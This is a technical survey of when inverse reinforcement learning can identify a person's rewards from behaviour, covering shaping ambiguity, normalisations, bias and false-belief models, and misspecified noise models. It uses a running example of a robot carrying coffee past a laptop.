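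In the kitchen example, a different discount factor helps distinguish the true costs from the shaped ones. With γ = 0.8, the true costs are 2.8 on the left and 3.4 on the right, so an impatient person still tends to go left. The shaped costs are 3.8 on the left and 3.4 on the right, so under them the same person would tend to go right.

It also shows that a second discount factor may not be enough. Watching both people would reveal that the left route costs 1 more than the right in its first stretch and 2 less in its second. But adding 5 to both second stretches would change no choice, so the observer still could not say what to do once the left door opens onto the desk. Watching someone after the builder's change would settle this, because the left route's advantage would grow from 1 to 2, so crossing the hall must have cost 1.

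The value-distinguishing condition is awkward to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent condition that a computer can test. The equations are written as a matrix with 2n columns. Adding a constant to the reward never affects behaviour, so the matrix's rank can be at most 2n − 1, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. If only the discount factor differs, a smaller matrix of the differences between the actions' effects is enough, and it needs a rank of n − 1. The kitchen example has four states, so the rank would need to be 3, but it is only 1 because the robot has a real choice in just one room.

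Random environments usually meet the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and all reached the required rank of 35. With real data, however, behaviour has to be estimated, and Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimate can cause large errors in the reward if the equations only just determine the answer.

Rolland and colleagues prove that if one part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the person's actions, then demonstrations from any number of people cannot fully determine the cost weights. For example, someone may love or hate windy days, but if they cannot affect the wind, this preference has no influence on what they do. The ambiguity is harmless until they can act on the preference, such as by closing a window.

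For this reason Rolland and colleagues also ask when the observer can do without fully identifying the reward. They conclude that every reward compatible with the demonstrations gives an optimal policy in a new environment exactly when watching a person there would rule out no further rewards. They tested this on a simulated grid with 400 states, where wind pushes the agent. The reward was never identifiable, but data from four experts who faced different distributions of wind were enough to plan correctly for other distributions.

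### One person with a deadline

Kim and colleagues found conditions under which one person in one environment is enough. They assume that actions have predictable results, that the person starts from a known state and has a fixed number of steps, and that the reward does not change over time.

The ratio between the probabilities of two trajectories gives the difference between their total rewards, which determines the totals up to a constant. Each total is the sum of the rewards for the trajectory's actions, so the trajectories give a set of linear equations for the individual rewards. Whether these equations have a unique solution depends on how varied the trajectories are.

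A robot that must alternate between the kitchen and one of two desks visits the kitchen five times and the desks five times in any ten consecutive stops. Its behaviour shows which desk it is meant to prefer, but adding 1 to the kitchen's reward and subtracting 1 from each desk's would leave the total reward for any ten-stop route unchanged. If the robot can also stay where it is, the number of visits to each place varies and this ambiguity disappears.

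The general condition is about loops, which are paths that return to where they started. Suppose the person can get from any state and action to any other and has enough steps. The individual rewards are then identifiable up to a constant exactly when no whole number greater than one divides the length of every loop. A single opportunity to stand still is enough, because it is a loop of length one. Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what mice value should build a maze in which the mice can stay put.

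The deadline explains why this does not contradict Cao and colleagues' result that one person is never enough. On the last step the person has no future to consider, so their choice reflects only immediate reward, and earlier choices reflect progressively more of the future. A person with a deadline is in effect several people with different horizons. Cao and colleagues extend the deadline result to unpredictable environments in which the available actions have sufficiently varied effects. Some such condition is necessary because, if the next state is random whatever the person does, preferring one state over another does not affect their behaviour.

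### Choosing one answer by convention

When more than one reward function fits the data, an observer can add an assumption that selects one. Economists often fix the reward of an *anchor action*, such as doing nothing, in each state. Kang presents the proof that this identifies all the other rewards, and describes the assumption as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent.

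*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the anchor action by fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state. An anchor action is the special case in which one action has all the weight. The observer then finds the reward by estimating the person's policy and solving a linear equation. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also uses a normalisation to select one reward, while *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a least-squares solution.

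A normalisation is harmless in the environment that produced the data, but in any other environment it can be a substantive assumption about the person's costs. In the kitchen, suppose the right door and the last stretch of each route serve as anchors, with their costs set to zero. The left door must then cost −1 to explain the same behaviour. If the builder now makes the right door open onto the desk, the true costs are 3 on the left and 1 on the right, but the normalised costs still favour the left, which gives a regret of 2. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* acknowledges that results for changed dynamics or discount factors depend on the normalisation. An anchor is therefore most useful when its true value is known. For medical decisions, the paper suggests setting rewards relative to standard care, using data on past outcomes.

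Another option is to assume that the reward is simple. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, consider rewards that can change over time, which leaves one unknown number for every state at every step. They propose two ways to choose:

- Select the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extends each period for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour, and then starts a new one. They prove that it finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time.
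- Select the reward that needs the fewest features, without specifying those features in advance. This is a harder problem, which they solve approximately.

These priors are reasonable when people's preferences are stable or have few components. But they cannot show that a particular person's preferences are like that, since a more complicated reward function would fit the behaviour equally well.

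Restricting the form of the reward can also remove the shaping ambiguity, for example by assuming that rewards depend only on where the person is and not on what they do. Kang examines *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, a method that relies on this restriction and trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the robot's. The method recovers the reward only if the dynamics are also predictable, the states are suitably connected and the training reaches its exact solution. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

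### What a known list of features removes

Losey and O'Malley assume that the robot knows the features, which is a strong restriction of this kind. It replaces a free number for every state and action with one weight per feature, so shaping is possible only if some combination of the features has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Rolland and colleagues show how much this can help in a simulated model of a firm's investment decisions. The model has 400 states and 20 actions, so there are 8,000 separate rewards. The firm's productivity changes independently of its decisions, which makes the rewards unidentifiable. The matrix for two firms has a rank of 552, but identification requires 799. But the true reward is a weighted sum of three features, which are output, remaining capital and investment. An observer who knows these features can identify the three weights exactly. The usual unknown constant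 also disappears, because no combination of the three features is constant.

The scale is also identifiable here, but only because the observer knows λ. A list of features doesn't separate β from θ in the Boltzmann model or reveal scale in the Gaussian feature model. It doesn't remove flat regions either, since the two routes past the laptop left one even though the robot knew both features. It can also introduce a new ambiguity if one feature is always a multiple of another or is the same for every trajectory. For example, the net change in the cup's height depends only on where the trip starts and ends, so demonstrations between one kitchen counter and one desk cannot reveal its weight. The robot doesn't need that weight to carry coffee to the same desk, but it would need it to choose between a high shelf and a low one.

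## Telling preferences apart from mistakes and false beliefs

Scale, shaping and duplicate features can hide a person's weights even when the robot has the right model of how that person chooses. The ambiguity is harder to resolve when the person may be mistaken. Suppose they think the laptop is 0.3 further toward the side where they pass than it really is, and judge both the detour and the closeness from that imagined position. With w = 0.75, they aim for a clearance of 1.5, but the actual clearance is 1.8.

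The features at 1.8 are 3.24 and 0.04, exactly the optimal values for w = 0.9. A robot that assumes the person knows where the laptop is will therefore conclude that they care about it more than they do. Take the Boltzmann model with β = 2 and the earlier prior, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. If the demonstrated clearances average 1.8, the robot's belief about w changes as follows:

| Demonstrations | Mean | Standard deviation |
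|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.763 | 0.117 |
| 10 | 0.846 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 0.894 | 0.025 |

After three demonstrations the estimate is nearly right, but only because the prior happens to keep it from moving further. After 100, the true value is almost six standard deviations from the mean, because the standard deviation measures the scatter in the person's choices and the misjudgement adds none. At the cluttered table, a robot that uses w = 0.9 passes at 1.64 when the person would want 1.2, and the regret is 0.24.

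Watching the person at the cluttered table might help. If they make the same error of 0.3 there, they pass at 1.5, which w = 0.9 can't explain without an error. An observer who allows for a constant error b has two equations, 2w + b = 1.8 and 2w/(2 − w) + b = 1.5. The solutions are w = 0.75 with b = 0.3, and w = 0.4 with b = 1. The first is more likely, because few people misjudge a laptop's position by as much as 1.

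This depends on the observer's assumption that the error is the same at both tables. If the error can differ between tables, every w fits. For example, w = 0.9 fits with an error of zero at the first table and −0.14 at the second.

### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem in general form. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The observer sees only the policy that the two produce together. Their argument runs as follows:

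1. Grant the observer complete knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every situation. Further demonstrations then add nothing.
2. Behaviour can rule out a planner and reward only if together they produce a different policy.
3. Every reward function belongs to some pair that produces the right policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return what the person does. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
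4. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits.
5. The intended pair is also about as simple as its exact reverse, in which the person wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it.
6. The intended pair is probably more complicated than the absurd ones.

Here are four explanations of someone who always passes the laptop at 1.5:

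| How the person chooses | What the person minds | What a robot that adopted these costs would do |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the lowest cost | The detour and closeness, with w = 0.75 | Pass at 1.5 |
| Takes the highest cost | The same costs with their signs reversed | Pass as far from 1.5 as the room allows |
| Follows a fixed habit | Nothing | Anything |
| Takes the lowest immediate cost | Doing anything other than what they do | Copy the person |

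The third premise has a one-line proof that Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, but the premise has a severe consequence. They cite an earlier theorem that, for any policy a robot follows, some reward function makes the robot's regret at least half of the worst possible regret. By the third premise, the observer cannot rule out that reward function.

The fourth premise measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. For any pair that fits, a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward yields the policy, so the policy needs a program at most slightly longer than the simplest pair's. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the absurd pairs, such as "ignore the reward and do this". The complexity of each absurd pair is therefore within a small constant of the simplest pair's. For the fifth premise, reversing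 a pair takes only two minus signs.

The size of the constant depends on the programming language, and under the usual prior each extra bit halves a program's probability. In a language where "minimize" took ten more bits than "maximize", the sane explanation could start out about a thousand times as probable as its reverse. But that advantage would come from the language someone chose before seeing any behaviour, and another language could make the reverse more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered complexity measures that count running time, and found that the difficulty remains.

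The sixth premise is only a conjecture. Its main support is that a realistic planner must record a great deal of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that captures such a person must include the sizes of both effects. The conclusion doesn't need this premise, because even if the intended pair were as simple as possible, it would only tie with the absurd ones.

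### Why better prediction does not settle it

Paul Christiano had raised the same difficulty in his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought the general problem was wide open.

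He argues that a perfect model of the person's behaviour only lets a machine imitate the person. To do better than the person, the machine needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so he calls the model of errors "the main affair". We can't choose that model in the usual way, by how well it predicts the data. At the laptop, "w = 0.9 and no misjudgement" and "w = 0.75 and a misjudgement of 0.3" both predict 1.8 perfectly. But a robot that can see the laptop should pass at 1.8 if the first explanation is right, and at 1.5 if the second is.

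Christiano accepts that the approach works in narrow domains, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is nearly right. His example is driving from one place to another, and carrying coffee past a laptop probably also qualifies. He doubts the approach extends to designing a city or running a company. He also thinks more cognitive science might show that the question is badly posed, since human decisions come from many interacting processes that may not serve any one set of goals.

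### Assumptions that separate the two

People constantly work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. On this view, the Gaussian feature model and the Boltzmann model each make a very strong normative assumption by fixing the planner in advance and leaving only the reward to be inferred.

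Much weaker assumptions would rule out the worst explanations. If we assume that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the explanation that the person chooses the highest-cost option. Cases like the misplaced laptop are harder because both explanations describe a sensible person.

Shared psychology can help, because an observer who knows roughly how people err can put a prior on planners. It helps less where people's judgements differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently, and other research in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

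The process that produces a choice is also evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who may want to win money from Bob or to flatter him by losing. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. In one version, Alice judges her chances from the cards, thinks she will win, and calls because she wants the money. In the other, she judges them from Bob's manner, thinks she will lose, and calls because she wants to flatter him. She calls in both versions, but anyone who could read her algorithm could tell which she wanted.

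The theorem concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't rule out this reply. But the reply requires the observer to know what the parts of the algorithm represent. A variable labelled as the chance of winning might represent something else, and the parts of a human brain aren't labelled.

### Procrastination and false beliefs

If the observer has a short list of likely biases, it can infer them together with the preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first short delay and slowly after that. If a delay of t days divides a reward's value by 1 + t, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23), so they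 plan to wait for the $110 and then choose the $100 when day 30 arrives.

A *naive* discounter doesn't foresee this change, while a *sophisticated* one plans around it. In the main example, someone sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. Someone who simply wanted doughnuts would have done better to go to an identical shop closer to the start. A naive discounter who prefers the cafe would take the route past the doughnut shop and give in when the doughnuts were close. A sophisticated discounter would take a longer route to avoid the temptation.

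The model is a Boltzmann planner with extra unknowns for the person's beliefs about which places are open, how steeply they discount future rewards, and whether they foresee their own changes of mind. Bayes' rule then gives a joint posterior over these unknowns and the person's preferences. If someone takes a longer route past a closed noodle shop, for example, the posterior includes the possibility that they like noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

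In one test, the person chose doughnuts twice and the cafe once, taking the long way round to reach it. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the cafe, while a model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people shown the same episodes, 54 per cent inferred a preference for the cafe, but this is weak support because an even split is within the reported 7-point margin of error. Stronger support comes from 120 people who already knew the person liked the cafe and rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the routes. The experiments measure agreement with human judges, since nobody knew the fictional diners' true preferences, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

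The same method can handle other kinds of mistake. Tan, Mann and colleagues model people who plan, act and then plan again, which lets an observer infer goals even from failed attempts (*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*).

A known bias can make preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. The observer benefits from this only if they know that the person is an optimist.

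### Learning biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn how a person plans. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough, since a person who wants the opposite of what their actions suggest, and always fails to get it, would also be consistent. So they further assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

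They represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. With known rewards, the method has two steps:

1. Train the network to reproduce the person's behaviour in the tasks where the rewards are known.
2. Hold the network fixed and, in each remaining task, adjust the rewards until its output matches the person's behaviour.

Without known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

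The tasks were random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. There were six kinds of simulated demonstrator: an optimal one, the two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted one, and two that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The score is the reward that a good planner earns by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the most it could earn. These are averages over the demonstrators:

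| Method | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal person | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes a Boltzmann person | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, learns the planner with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, learns the planner from an optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network, learns the planner from scratch | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner, assumes an optimal person | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

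The score of 2.6 is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without known rewards or a reason to think the person is competent, the method cannot distinguish a reward function from its negative.

Learning the planner gave the best overall averages, but it gained almost nothing over assuming optimality when the demonstrators were biased but not noisy. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased person in these grids usually still reaches the best square, which is most of what the observer needs to know. Learning the planner helped most clearly with noisy hyperbolic discounters. For the naive ones, learning with known rewards scored 98.5, compared with 77.3 for assuming the person was Boltzmann-rational.

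For demonstrators without noise, the exact planner did better than any of the networks, even though it modeled most of those demonstrators incorrectly. Shah and colleagues conclude that the errors from the network's approximations outweighed the benefit of its flexibility, and they recommend combining data with knowledge of human biases. The exact planner did badly with noisy demonstrators, but the comparison did not include an exact planner designed for noise. All the demonstrators were simulated, and each had one bias that never changed. Real people may well have different biases in different tasks.

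### What the person can see and what they expect

A person can also have accurate but incomplete information. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, study an agent that has to reach a target in a room with one light. The further the agent is from the light, the less accurately it perceives its own position. Its best plan is to go towards the light first, to find out where it is itself, and then to the target. An observer could easily mistake this for a preference for light.

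One method models the agent as running a Kalman filter on its own noisy perceptions and acting on the result. The observer can't see those perceptions, so it keeps a probability distribution over what the agent currently believes and updates it as the agent moves. This gives a likelihood that depends on both the costs and the perceptual noise. From 100 simulated trajectories of an agent that had no preference for light, the method recovered values close to the true ones. A maximum entropy method with no model of perception inferred that the agent wanted to be near the light.

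In a simulated reaching task, the median relative error of the new method's estimates was 0.11, compared with 0.93 for the maximum entropy method. Both methods were tested on agents that perceive and plan as the new method assumes, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the new method would be with people.

Ordinary uncertainty would not cause the same confusion at the laptop. If the person's clearance is off by a random amount that averages to zero, the expected cost of every clearance rises by the same variance, so the best one doesn't change. The light matters because moving towards it reduces the uncertainty. By contrast, an observer would have to include a constant misjudgement of 0.3 in the model as a further unknown.

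Economists face the same choice about what to include. According to Rawat and Rust, choices alone can't identify both a person's rewards and their beliefs about what their actions will lead to. With ten states and three actions, a person's behaviour can be described by 20 independent numbers, but their beliefs about which state follows each action involve 300 probabilities, not counting the rewards. Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the observer can estimate separately. In the laptop example, this means assuming that the person knows where the laptop is, which gives w = 0.9.

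It is sometimes safer to assume that the reward is known and infer the person's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. The researchers took that reward as known and restricted the form the beliefs could take, which let them infer how the players thought serve direction affected their chances. In the same way, someone who already knew that w was 0.75 could infer the misjudgement of 0.3 from the clearance of 1.8.

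Beliefs also matter for predicting what someone will do in a different environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove that an AI agent's past behaviour only partly shows how it will choose in a changed environment, even when the observer can see the utility it receives, because different beliefs can fit the same behaviour.

### People who are still learning

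Some mistakes fade with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone learn what they like, such as a viewer trying different genres of film. The observer sees which films the viewer chooses but not how much the viewer enjoys them.

The first kind of learner is *no-regret*, meaning that its average shortfall per choice shrinks to zero compared with always taking the best option. An observer can do nearly as well as this learner by guessing each time that the learner's last choice was the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the learner's.

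But the observer can't be sure of learning how much better the best option is. Suppose the learner picks the first option every time. This is a no-regret strategy whether the first option is the only good one or all the options are equally good. The learner behaves identically in both cases, so any guess about the size of the difference must be badly wrong in at least one of them, however long the observer watches.

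The second kind of learner follows the Boltzmann rule using its current estimates of the rewards, which converge to the true values. Its less frequent choices then show how much it values the other options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimate each option's reward by taking the logarithm of the frequency with which the learner chooses it and dividing by β, which the observer has to know. They prove that if the learner's total error over T choices grows no faster than √T, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is weak when the learner rarely tries some options.

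Something similar happens in the laptop example if the person gradually learns where the laptop is. Suppose the misjudgement is 0.3 on the first trip, half of that on the second, a third of it on the third, and so on. The robot's estimate, which is half the average clearance, is then 0.794 after ten trips and 0.758 after 100, so the effect of the early mistakes fades. If the person never learns where the laptop is, the estimate stays at 0.9 however many trips the robot observes.

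## How far a wrong noise model distorts the weights

When the person misjudged the laptop's position by 0.3, the robot's estimate of w rose from 0.75 to 0.9. Fitting the Gaussian feature model to a Boltzmann person raised it only to 0.777. Every model of a person is wrong somewhere, so a designer needs to know how much each kind of error changes the weights.

### Errors that leave the best action unchanged

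In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) use *behavioural model* to mean the rule that turns rewards into a policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner. The person has a true reward R and acts according to one behavioural model, g, while the observer assumes another, f. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). f is *robust* to g if R′ is an acceptable substitute for R, whatever R is. The definition also requires that f would lead to an acceptable reward if it were the correct model, and that f can produce every policy g produces.

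The weaker standard of acceptability requires R and R′ to have the same optimal policies in the environment. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

Under the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model of action-by-action choice is robust if and only if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability is a Boltzmann policy for some reward, and under that reward the most frequent action is the best one. The observer therefore finds the right action even if the person makes large mistakes at least as often as small ones.

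By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about β, an error that multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number. Suppose three routes cost 1, 2 and 3, and a person takes them on 80, 5 and 15 per cent of trips. A robot that assumes the Boltzmann model correctly infers that the first route is best but ranks the third above the second, so it will take the third if the first is closed.

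A model that assumes optimal behaviour makes no allowance for error, so a single kind of mistake will make it treat a wrong action as optimal.

The Boltzmann model's tolerance also applies only to the environment that produced the data. In the example of the two routes past the laptop, a person might take the wrong one on 2 per cent of trips, however much worse it is. An observer who assumes β = 2 then infers w = 0.743 for everyone whose w is above 0.5. With that estimate, the robot always takes the right route at that table. At the second table, where the wide route has a detour of 12, it goes over the laptop, which gives someone with w = 0.9 a regret of 2.4.

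None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even by the weaker standard, because potential shaping changes costs in a way that preserves behaviour for one discount factor but not for another. For the impatient person in the kitchen, with γ = 0.8, the left route costs 2.8 and the right route 3.4. A Boltzmann observer who knows β but assumes γ = 1 learns only that the left route's total cost is 0.6 lower. If the right route's costs stay the same, costs of 7 for the left door and −3.6 for the stretch after it fit this difference exactly. But with those costs and γ = 0.8, the left route would cost 4.12 and the right route still 3.4, so the person would go right.

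The same argument works for any behavioural model whose predictions don't change under reward shaping. Skalse and Abate found the result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They also note that restricting the set of possible rewards can remove the counterexamples, so a robot that already has the features may not have this problem.

These theorems count any change in the optimal policies as a failure, even if the new policies are almost as good. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces this yes-or-no test with a measure of error, and concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

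### When a small model error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin with a pessimistic theorem but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They measure the error in the human model by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its assumed probability, averaged over what the person actually does. It is zero when the assumed model matches the true one.

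The first theorem concerns problems with continuous actions. For any dataset and any assumed model, one can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to that model, but whose weights the observer infers with a squared error greater than half the largest possible.

The construction adds a narrow spike to the probability density of the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. Suppose someone with w = 0.25 follows the Boltzmann model with β = 2, and so usually passes the laptop at about 0.5. They are also drawn to clearances within half a millionth of 1.5, where their probability density is 10 instead of 0.11. They choose a clearance in that range only about once in 100,000 trips, so the divergence from the Boltzmann model is below 0.0001, but 1.5 becomes the clearance with the highest probability density. If the data contain only clearances in that range,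 the observer infers w = 0.75. Hong and colleagues regard this as unlikely in practice, and in the laptop example such a dataset would almost never occur.

Their second theorem bounds the error when the log-likelihood always curves downwards as a function of the weights, at a rate of at least c. The expected squared error is then at most 2D/c, where D is the divergence at the true weights. With unlimited data and a single weight, the reasoning is short:

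1. Let w be the true weight and ŵ the one that fits best under the assumed model. Let G be the amount by which the expected log-likelihood at ŵ exceeds that at w.
2. Since ŵ is the maximum and the curvature is at least c, G is at least (c/2)(ŵ − w)².
3. G also equals the divergence at w minus the divergence at ŵ. Divergences are never negative, so G is at most D.
4. Therefore (ŵ − w)² is at most 2D/c.

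For the person who misplaces the laptop, D = β × 0.3² = 0.18 and c = 8β = 16. The bound is 0.0225, which equals the squared error, 0.15².

The constant c is in effect the least Fisher information that a demonstration can provide under the assumed model. With two routes and β = 2, the curvature falls from 64 at w = 0.5 to 0.09 at w = 1. For the person with w = 0.9 who errs on 2 per cent of trips, the divergence is 0.032, less than a fifth of that for the misplaced laptop. But the error in w is 0.157, slightly larger than in the laptop case, and the bound allows an error several times larger than that.

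Both lines of work can be right, mainly because they make different assumptions. Skalse and Abate give every state and action its own reward, so shaping creates directions in which the likelihood is completely flat, and they require inference to succeed for every possible reward. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify the weights and that the likelihood is curved in every direction. They also measure the distance between weights, so changing a weight from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a small error even if it reverses the robot's choice of route.

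They show that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor, but the multiplier can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, their upper bound on the divergence is 500. The curvature assumption can also fail in ordinary problems. In a three-by-three grid they describe, going up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

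Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than these worst cases. In three simulated grids, people either underestimated a 30 per cent chance of slipping or were short-sighted, and the reward error rose less than proportionally with the divergence. Ten real people then played a spacecraft landing game, and the observer had to infer where the landing pad was. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players' pooled data, then gradually moved the observer's model from near-optimal play towards that policy. The error in the inferred position fell as the model got closer to the imitation policy.

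This is reasonable evidence that ordinary human errors are not like the spike. But it comes from problems with one unknown parameter, and the game tested errors along only one path between two policies.

### Setting β too high or too low

A wrong β can do harm when there are only a few demonstrations, though it is harmless by Skalse and Abate's standards, which concern unlimited data. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how a wrong β affects learning from demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, and emergency stops.

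Ghosal and colleagues gave a simulated robot five pieces of feedback about a grid whose coloured squares had unknown rewards. The robot either assumed β = 1 or used a value first fitted to the same person's feedback on four known reward functions, collected five times for each. When people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, the fitted value gave much lower regret, close to that of a robot that knew the true β. Setting β too low did less harm than setting it too high, so they recommend erring on the low side.

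Part of their explanation is that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also argue that a low β is safe with a perfect demonstrator, because the true reward is still a best fit. Their proof leaves out the normalising sum, and although the claim holds when the person can choose any clearance, it can fail when there are only two routes. In that case, a perfect demonstrator with w = 0.75 always takes the wide route, and the best fit is w = 1 for every positive β.

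The laptop example gives another reason for caution about the advice. Suppose that w = 0.75, the true β is 2, and the robot has the earlier prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. If it acts on its posterior mean, its average regret is as follows:

| Assumed β | After 1 demonstration | After 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.13 | 0.023 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.025 |

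A robot that ignored the demonstrations would have a regret of 0.25. After ten demonstrations, the low value gives by far the most regret because it keeps the robot close to a poor prior. The high value adds little regret because slips on either side of 1.5 cancel out. But it makes the robot overconfident, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.016 when its typical error is about 0.08. This would matter if the robot used its uncertainty to decide whether to ask for help.

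Ghosal and colleagues also tried fitting β to people with systematic biases. This helped with people who were short-sighted or who attended only to the most intense part of an experience, but not with optimists or pessimists. The best type of feedback also depended on β, with demonstrations most informative when people were highly rational and comparisons better when they were very noisy. A noisy demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge number of trajectories, most of which reveal little, whereas the robot can choose an informative pair for the person to compare.

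In a study with seven people and deliberately slippery controls, fitting β improved inference from demonstrations but made no difference to inference from comparisons, which people answered nearly perfectly. Seven people are too few to say how large the benefit is. The method also assumes that people can pursue a reward function researchers give them the same way they pursue their own.

### Biases that reveal more than rational behaviour

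Fitting β treats a bias as extra noise, which discards the information that a known bias, like the optimist's, can carry. *Human irrationality* measures that information in simulated drivers who plan 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. Each driver has one of four reward functions, and the observer knows how far ahead the driver plans. Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead behaved much the same under all four reward functions. Those who planned 3 or 5 steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged between two cars.

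The researchers scored the observer by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. An observer that has learned nothing gives each of the four reward functions a probability of one quarter, for a loss of 1.386. The observer learned most from the worst planners. Its average loss was 1.383 for the 7-step drivers, 0.824 for the 5-step drivers and 0.690 for the 3-step drivers. The last figure corresponds to a probability of about one half for the true function.

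In 20 small random environments, the researchers also had the observer treat biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. Inference was sometimes so poor that the observer would have done better to keep its prior. An observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This suggests that a designer should worry more about leaving out an important bias than about measuring its strength exactly, although all the people in these tests were simulated.

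### Options the person did not have

The robot also needs the right list of alternatives to compute the Boltzmann model's normalising sum. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheap ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging.

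In the laptop example, suppose a person with w = 0.75 has a stiff shoulder and can manage only clearances of 0 and 0.2. They choose 0.2, which is evidence that they want more distance. But if the robot thinks the options were 0.2, 1 and 1.5, they seem to have chosen the smallest. The best fit is then w = 0, and the robot carries the coffee directly over the laptop, with a regret of 2.25.

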